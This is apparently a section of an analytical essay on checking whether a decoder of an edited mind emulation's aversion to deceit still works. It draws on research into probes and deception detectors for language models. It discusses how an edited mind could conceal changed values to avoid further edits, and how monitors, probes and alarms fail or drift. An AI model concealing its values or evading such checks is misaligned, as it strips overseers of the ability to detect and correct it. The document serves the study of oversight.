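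Agreement between decoders, however, does not rule out that they are all wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, counts the possibilities for a classifier that sorts ten items into two groups. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 286 combinations of how many items belong in each group and how many of each the classifier gets right. If it puts four items in one group and six in the other, 35 combinations remain, including one where it is right about all ten items and one where it is wrong about all ten. An edit that reverses every decoder's answers leaves their disagreements unchanged, so it does not trigger the alarm.

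The keepers could enter the original person's known attitudes as one more judge. Corrada-Emmanuel allows any proposed answer key to serve as a judge, but notes that logic alone cannot show whether the key or the other judges are mistaken. The alarm sounds both after edit C, when the old attitudes are right and the decoders are wrong, and after edit D, when the reverse is true.

### Doubts about the original labels

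Step 1 assumes that the keepers have good labels for the person before the edit, but researchers who study language models often lack such labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough clearly deceptive or clearly honest examples to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a system acts to give someone a false belief. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably reacting to a cue, as an opossum does when it plays dead, whereas a poker player who bluffs would act differently if they had different beliefs about the opponent. The two kinds of behavior can look identical on any single occasion, so researchers have to vary the circumstances to tell them apart. The original person's honesty could similarly have been a habit, in which case the keepers trained their decoder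 of aversion on the wrong thing.

Role-play makes the labels even less clear. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent, and the President asked it whether documents were safe. The model falsely assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing a story. Other prompts may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, so it may have believed its false statements about its identity.

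Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by training known beliefs into models, but concluded that researchers would still have to check whether the beliefs took hold, with the same methods they would use on any other model. The keepers can therefore get a state label from a planted attitude only to the extent that they can already recognise the attitude by other means. *Did you lie* describes an attempt to meet this standard. It reports that most existing models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and introduces 13 models whose written reasoning contains evidence of the contrary belief. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on lying produced by training than on lying produced by a prompt.

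A decoder trained on correct labels may still learn the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a Llama model. The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in others. A decoder of aversion to deceit could likewise have learned to detect that the person expected disapproval, since the two might nearly always have occurred together before the edit.

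Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes and acts on. If the keepers refit a decoder after edit D using the person's old attitudes as labels, they make the same reversal, and the new decoder hides the change as a realigned one would.

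In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if information can be decoded from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Decoders applied to brain scans recover a moving pattern's direction more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex respond to motion at all. The decoder seems to exploit a bias in the responses that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a similar point with a simulation in which a decoder recovered numbers stored in binary from their decimal features.

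A decoder that reads a by-product of an attitude can work well for years, because the two occur together in an unedited brain. An edit could then change the attitude and leave the by-product in place. An edit could also change only the by-product, and the decoder would fail although nothing the mind uses had changed.

### Converging evidence in place of a criterion

Psychologists have long measured traits such as anxiety without independent knowledge of the true values, and their methods offer a reply to the five-step argument. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished several ways to validate a test. In criterion-oriented validation, the most familiar, the investigator compares the test with an independent measure of whatever it should predict. Construct validity is for attributes that have no such measure. The investigator sets out a theory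 of how the attribute relates to other attributes and to observable things, then checks whether the test results fit. This web of relations is called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

For aversion to deceit, the theory might predict that a person hesitates before lying, dislikes a lie more when it harms the victim more, avoids dishonest colleagues and doesn't mind a surprise party. If the edited emulation behaves this way and the decoder's readings rise and fall accordingly, it would be a strange coincidence if the decoder were broken or the values had changed undetected. On this view, the keepers never had ground truth about the original person either. They had a large body of consistent evidence, and they can collect the same kind again.

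The strength of the reply depends on whether the rival explanations predict different findings. Suppose the keepers begin with even odds between edit C and edit D, then make five independent findings that are each three times as likely if the old attitudes survived. The odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in favor of survival. But if the emulation conceals its new attitudes well enough to make each finding equally likely on both explanations, the odds stay even however many such findings the keepers make.

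Faking a whole web of relations is much harder than being honest in one car sale, because the emulation would have to hesitate for the right length of time, choose the right friends and make the right exceptions without a lapse. Varied tests therefore give better evidence than extra repetitions of one test. Concealment becomes less likely as the variety grows, though it never becomes impossible.

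The theory describes people whose brains have not been edited, so an edit that changes the relation between aversion and hesitation would make a working decoder appear to fail. Even in psychology, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The method may be sound, but its familiarity is not evidence that anyone has applied it well to a particular decoder.

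### Whether there is a fact for the decoder to match

The argument so far has assumed that the edited mind has definite values, which a reading either matches or misses. Philosophers disagree about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists hold that believing something typically involves having an internal representation with that content. Interpretivists hold that a mind has a belief or desire if attributing it makes good sense of what the mind does. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the second view, in which a system has a mental state to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent in that state.

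If behaviour partly constitutes values, as interpretivists hold, then a mind that would behave honestly in every possible situation has honest values. Interpretivists would therefore reject an extreme form of edit D in which the mind would never deceive anyone, watched or unwatched. They would call that mind honest and the decoder's reading of indifference mistaken. A representationalist could reply that the decoder is right because the mind's internal state still represents deceit as acceptable.

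In ordinary concealment, by contrast, a mind acts honestly because it suspects a test, but would deceive someone if it were sure that nobody could find out. Both views can accept that its values have changed, because this is a fact about its behaviour even if the keepers never manage to create a situation that would reveal it. Interpretivism therefore removes the hardest case in principle, but gives the keepers little practical help with ordinary concealment, which is more likely.

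It also implies that some questions about values have no answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket. Similarly, if none of a person's possible choices would distinguish a dislike of deceiving people from a dislike of losing their trust, there may be no fact about which the person has. Two decoders could give different answers in such cases without either being wrong.

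Interpretation also needs standards because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour makes sense if the interpreter attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein connect their criteria to the principle of charity, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed in different forms. In Davidson's version, an interpreter must start by assuming that the other person's beliefs are mostly true and coherent. The same principle would favour edit C over a version of edit D in which the mind objects to washing a car but not to lying first. It helps less with the concealed variant, because pretending to be honest to avoid another edit is a coherent plan.

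An attitude might also have no internal representation. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attacking move, although it has no representation of that kind of move and finds each one through a fresh search. If someone's honesty worked like this, a decoder could only read things that tend to accompany it, and any edit could break that correlation.

### What intervention adds

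Step 5 overlooks the evidence that the keepers can get by changing the activity that the decoder reads and observing what the mind then does. Herrmann and Levinstein include this among their four criteria and call it "use". If some direction in a language model's activity encodes its belief that umbrellas keep people dry, pushing the activity along that direction towards falsehood should make the model worse at advising people what to carry in the rain. A correlation between activity and attitude would not show that the network uses the activity, because a decoder can read a by-product that the network ignores.

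For the edited emulation, the keepers could push the activity one way or the other while it considers a proposal:

| | Push towards (+1, 0) | Push towards (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit C | More willing to deceive | Less willing |
| Edit D, acting on its attitudes | Less willing | More willing |
| Edit D, concealed | No change | No change |
| Network no longer uses these units | No change | No change |

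An effect in the direction given in the first row would be strong evidence for edit C over either version of edit D, and the keepers could obtain it without state labels or a planted attitude. It would show what the activity does now, regardless of what it did before the edit. The keepers should still use the original network to calibrate the strength of the push.

If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous. The last two rows are identical, and even after edit C, a copy that the push had made indifferent to deceit might decide to hide that indifference. Testing the same push on the original narrows the possibilities. If it reliably changed the original's behaviour but not the edited version's, either the network has stopped using that activity or something now prevents the activity from affecting what the emulation does.

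Herrmann and Levinstein explain why such experiments are harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should follow the word with "is" instead of "are". The effect of a belief depends on the model's goals, since a truthful model and a deceitful one would both do better with true beliefs but would behave quite differently. Aversion to deceit should affect choices more directly, but other motives affect them too. An emulation that feared punishment might refuse to lie no matter how much its keepers reduced its aversion to deceit.

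The keepers could also change the beliefs that make concealment worthwhile. Smith and colleagues note that an observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. If a copy came to believe that nobody was watching and then began to lie, its desires would be much clearer. But to be sure that the copy held this belief, the keepers would need either behavioural evidence, which the copy might be faking, or a belief decoder that still worked after the edit.

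## Combining the checks and deciding whether to trust the decoder

No single check is enough to decide whether to trust the decoder, so the keepers need an order in which to run the checks and a rule for acting on the results. They should write the rule before the edit, when they don't yet know which result would be convenient. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch-scan spelling*, the researchers had set a minimum sensitivity of 80 percent for a decoder that detects attempted clicks. When sensitivity fell below that, they retrained the decoder on 15 minutes of new recordings and froze it again. The keepers can't measure an attitude decoder's sensitivity directly after an edit, so their rule has to be based on the checks.

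### An order of work

The steps below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and only the fifth deliberately alters a copy's attitudes.

1. Present the reference set again and compare each stimulus's new score with its old one. If the scores differ no more than they did between repeat runs of the original, go straight to step 4, because an edit elsewhere in the network could still have changed what the activity leads to.
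2. Test whether the distribution of scores along the decoder's direction has moved, treating the neutral stimuli as a separate group.
3. Compare the representations, and measure how far the activity has rotated as well as how similar it is.
4. Run the behavioural probes and compare the emulation's choices with the decoder's readings.
5. If real doubt remains, plant known attitudes in copies.
6. Keep, recalibrate, refit or retire the decoder.

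In the two-activation example, the checks would give these results:

| | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D | Edit D, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each proposal | Rises by 1 | Unrelated to old score | Sign reversed | Sign reversed | Sign reversed |
| Distribution of scores | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| CKA | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
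| Rotation of activity | 0° | 90° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| Agreement with behaviour (85% before) | 69% | 50% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| Planted attitudes | Misreads indifference | Misreads both | Misreads both | Reads both | Reads both, if the mind has no motive to fake them |
| Right decision | Recalibrate | Refit | Refit, or reverse every answer | Keep | Keep |

The first four rows are the same for edit C and both versions of edit D, so keepers who stopped after step 3 might replace a working decoder. Duan recommends realignment as the default first repair. That makes sense for a probe of harmful prompts, but realigning after edit D would hide the change of values, so the keepers should not realign anything before step 4.

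Activity and behaviour can also diverge even when both checks are working. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a language model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59 to 51 percent, but refitted probes for the same information showed no clear trend. In such a case, a decoder may still read the activity correctly but become worse at predicting what the network will do.

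Recalibration is enough only when the scores have shifted or stretched without losing their order. Even then, moving the threshold can set only one error rate, and that choice determines the other. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold after their worst Mistral update, the probe again flagged about 1 percent of harmless prompts but caught 35 percent of harmful ones, down from 40 percent before the update.

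They also tried moving the threshold until the probe flagged the same share of all incoming prompts as before, which requires no prompts known to be harmless. If harmful prompts had meanwhile risen from 1 to 5 percent of the total, the probes caught only 21 to 23 percent of them on the main dataset, little more than half the rate before the updates. The equivalent mistake with an emulation would be to move the threshold until the decoder again classified half the proposals as "averse". The readings would then not show any real change in how often the emulation was averse.

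### How far to believe an alarm

The probability that an alarm is right depends on how often decoders fail in the first place. If b is the share of cases in which the decoder fails, s is the share of failures that trigger the alarm (sensitivity) and c is the share of working decoders that don't (specificity), then

P(failure, given an alarm) = sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

For their estimated-rate check, Shire and Kim found a sensitivity of 0.918 and a specificity of 0.898. Combining these with Duan's rates of big drops gives the following results per 1,000 cases:

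| Share of cases that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Failures among cases with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (LoRA) | 398 | 58 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 1.9% (quantization) | 17 | 100 | 15% | 0.2% |

The same alarm is therefore strong evidence of failure after one kind of edit and weak evidence after another. These figures are only illustrative, because Duan counted losses of ranking as failures, while Shire and Kim counted damaged thresholds. By Shire and Kim's definition, about 66 percent of the thresholds they tested failed, and about 95 percent of the alarms were correct.

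A check's sensitivity also depends on how the network was modified. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral themselves, the check caught 97.5 percent of damaged thresholds after training on safety data but only 11 percent after training on general instructions. The 11 percent figure is rough because fewer than two thresholds were damaged on average. Still, a mild edit may cause only a few failures and make them hard to detect.

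How the keepers should act on a given probability of failure depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that relying on a broken decoder would be 20 times as bad as replacing a good one unnecessarily. The keepers should then stop relying on the decoder whenever its probability of failure is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. After an edit like LoRA, a decoder that had triggered no alarm would still have a 6.5 percent probability of failure, which is over that limit, so the keepers would need behavioural evidence before they could keep using it.

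### When checks share a cause of error

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the chance of getting one when the decoder has failed, divided by the chance when it hasn't. For the estimated-rate check this is 0.918/0.102, or 9. An alarm from this check multiplies the odds of failure by 9, which raises a starting probability of 1.9 percent to 15 percent. An alarm from a second, independent check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the probability to 61 percent.

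But suppose that 8 percent of harmless edits come with a change to the emulation's simulated surroundings, and that this change sets off both checks. Each check still has a false-alarm rate of 10.2 percent, but both now give false alarms together on about 8 percent of harmless edits, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. If they still detect real failures independently, the ratio for two alarms is 10.5 instead of 81 and the probability of failure is 17 percent, so the second alarm adds almost nothing.

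Duan's add-on and merged LoRA adapters are a real example of probe failures with a shared cause. Of the probes that had a big drop in either condition, 98 percent had one in both. If the drops were independent and each condition affected 43 percent of the probes, that figure would be only about 28 percent. Testing a probe under both conditions therefore gave little more evidence than testing it under one.

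Dependence between checks is more dangerous when none of them raises an alarm. Suppose that edits cause failure 43 percent of the time, and that a tenth of those failures resemble edit C, which neither CKA nor any comparison of distributions can detect. The probability of failure can't fall below 7 percent, however many of these checks the keepers run without an alarm. If the keepers multiplied the likelihood ratios for three checks that raised no alarm, as though the checks were independent, they would calculate 0.06 percent.

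The keepers can measure some of this dependence by running every check on the same sham edits and the same copies with planted attitudes, then counting how often the checks are wrong on the same case. They will also learn more from one test of the scores and one of behaviour than from two tests of the scores.

### Predicting which decoders to check first

An emulation might have hundreds of decoders for different attitudes and brain regions, and the keepers may not have time to run behavioural and planted tests on all of them. Duan trained models to predict how much AUC each probe would lose, using only information available before anyone evaluated the probe on the edited network, including the type of edit, the probe's layer and original AUC, and the distance between the average activity for positive and negative cases.

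He compared the predictions with a simpler method that looked up the average loss in similar past cases. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUC, when everything of one kind was left out of the training data:

| Left out of training | Best lookup | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of edits | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
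| One language model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three. Rechecking 30 percent of the probes in the order the predictor ranked them found as many as 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the methods Duan compared it with.

He describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". With a correlation of 0.7, some failures still appear near the bottom of the list, and because the predictor was trained to find decoders whose ranking gets worse, it could miss one whose threshold fails while its AUC holds. It also has to be trained on a record of past edits and their effects on decoders. Nobody has such a record for emulations, and the weak result for a new language model suggests that a record compiled from other networks might not help much.

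### Many small edits

An emulation might receive dozens of small repairs over several years, and each version could pass a comparison with the one before it even as the total change became large. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this problem "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and simulate it for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

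In one simulation, each proposed version was slightly worse at either detecting disease (sensitivity) or clearing healthy patients (specificity), and better at the other by half as much. When the regulator compared each proposal only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity fell by a similar amount. When the regulator compared each proposal with the original, sensitivity ended at 0.779.

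The fixed reference did badly in another simulation, where the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The original version's sensitivity was only 0.697, so almost any later version passed, and the final sensitivity was 0.749. Comparing with the last approved version gave a final sensitivity of 0.801. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far, which gave good results in both simulations (0.778 and 0.799).

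Language models show how such changes might add up. Shire and Kim tested probes across two successive training steps of Tulu 3, a Llama model. With the threshold set for 5 percent false positives, the first step reduced the detection rate to 63 percent of its previous value and the second to 90 percent. Neither drop reached their limit for damage, which was half. If the two changes multiplied, though, the rate would fall to 56 percent of its original value, close to that limit. They trained a new probe before each step, so no single probe went through both. Changes in a probe's direction can also accumulate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that probes refitted repeatedly during fine-tuning ended as much as about 90 degrees from their original direction.

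Regulators have also had to choose which earlier version to compare a change with. Under draft US guidance summarised by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), makers of medical devices should compare each change with the version the regulator last cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since. The final version, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), describes a related production rule that requires manufacturers to validate a process if later inspection cannot fully verify its results, and to revalidate it where appropriate when it changes. An attitude decoder is similar, since later inspection cannot fully verify its results.

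If a monitor's reference updates automatically, it can start to treat failures as normal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts when a simulated robot is about to fail. The monitor flagged 94 percent of failed attempts when it adjusted its alarm threshold only after successes, but only 29 percent when it adjusted the threshold after every attempt. The keepers should therefore keep the scores from the original network and add scores from each approved version. If an edit is supposed to remove a fear of spiders, they can set a new reference for the spider stimuli alone and record why.

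### Adding up weak evidence

Frequent testing makes false alarms likely. If the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 10.2 percent, 20 harmless edits have an 88 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes slow drift harder to detect. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that a series of separate tests can accumulate errors and fail to protect against gradual decline.

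A cumulative-sum test addresses this by carrying evidence forward from one test to the next. It belongs to statistical process control, a set of methods for monitoring factory output that *Increasing Robustness of Brain–Computer Interfaces* adapts to find faulty channels in brain implants. Suppose that after each edit the keepers score a fresh batch of neutral stimuli. Let xₜ be the difference between the batch's average and the original's, divided by the amount such averages normally vary. The running total is

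Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops small random differences from building up. The keepers raise an alarm when S passes a limit, here 4:

| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the original (x) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Running total (S) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

No single difference reaches 2, a common limit for a one-off test, but the total sets off the alarm after the sixth edit. If nothing had drifted, this rule would give a false alarm about once every 340 tests, compared with once every 44 for the one-off limit. If the keepers replaced the original's average with the latest version's after every edit, the differences would be smaller and the total might never reach 4.

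The formula detects only rising scores, so the keepers need a second total for falling ones. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) gives an example from language models that got worse during further training. A monitor that checked for changes in activity in only one direction did not detect the damage from duplicated training data at all, while a two-sided version raised an alarm within 60 steps in every run. The model's prediction error on held-out text, where researchers could measure it, gave an earlier warning than either monitor.

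One extreme result can also push the total over the limit. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* reports that bursts of noise, such as lost wireless data, increased the distance between distributions but should not trigger recalibration. The people running an emulation can restart it from the saved state and repeat the test before acting on an extreme result.

A cumulative-sum test on scores shows that they have drifted, but it can't show that the readings have become wrong. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduces sequential tests that respond only to a rise in actual errors and control false alarms however long the monitoring lasts. These tests need at least some correct labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) attempts to do the same without labels, but the result by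 Garg and colleagues implies that such a method must depend on assumptions about how the data change.

### Refitting and the source of the labels

To refit the decoder, the keepers need examples of the edited network's activity, each labeled with the attitude present. They can easily record the activity, but after the edit they can't be sure which attitude is present. The old decoder's readings may no longer be reliable enough to use as labels.

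Duan and Shire and Kim trained their probes with logistic regression, which fits the boundary that best reproduces the training labels. If those labels come from the old decoder, the old boundary reproduces them perfectly, so with enough examples the new decoder copies the old one, including its mistakes. The two decoders would then agree almost every time, and the keepers might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

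A different fitting method can update the decoder after a small change. Suppose that an edit turns the activity by 30 degrees, so that the old decoder is still right 96 percent of the time. The keepers sort the new activity by the old decoder's readings, then point the new decoder from the average "indifferent" state to the average "averse" one. The new direction turns by about 27 degrees, and accuracy returns to almost 97.7 percent. After a 90-degree turn the method recovers nothing, because the old readings are unrelated to the attitudes, and after a 180-degree turn it learns the reversed answers. Implants that retrain themselves in the background also depend on the decoder still working well, as *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* notes.

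The other sources of labels also have weaknesses. Labels based on the original person's attitudes would hide a real change in those attitudes. Labels based on behaviour are better if the emulation acts on its attitudes, but after the concealed version of edit D they would train the new decoder to output the pretended attitudes. Copies with planted attitudes avoid both problems if the planted attitudes take hold and resemble natural ones, and the keepers can hold back some of the copies to test the new decoder.

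If the keepers trust none of these sources, or if a refit decoder also fails on the copies they held back, they should retire the decoder. They could then limit the emulation to work where its values matter less, or return to the version they saved before the edit.
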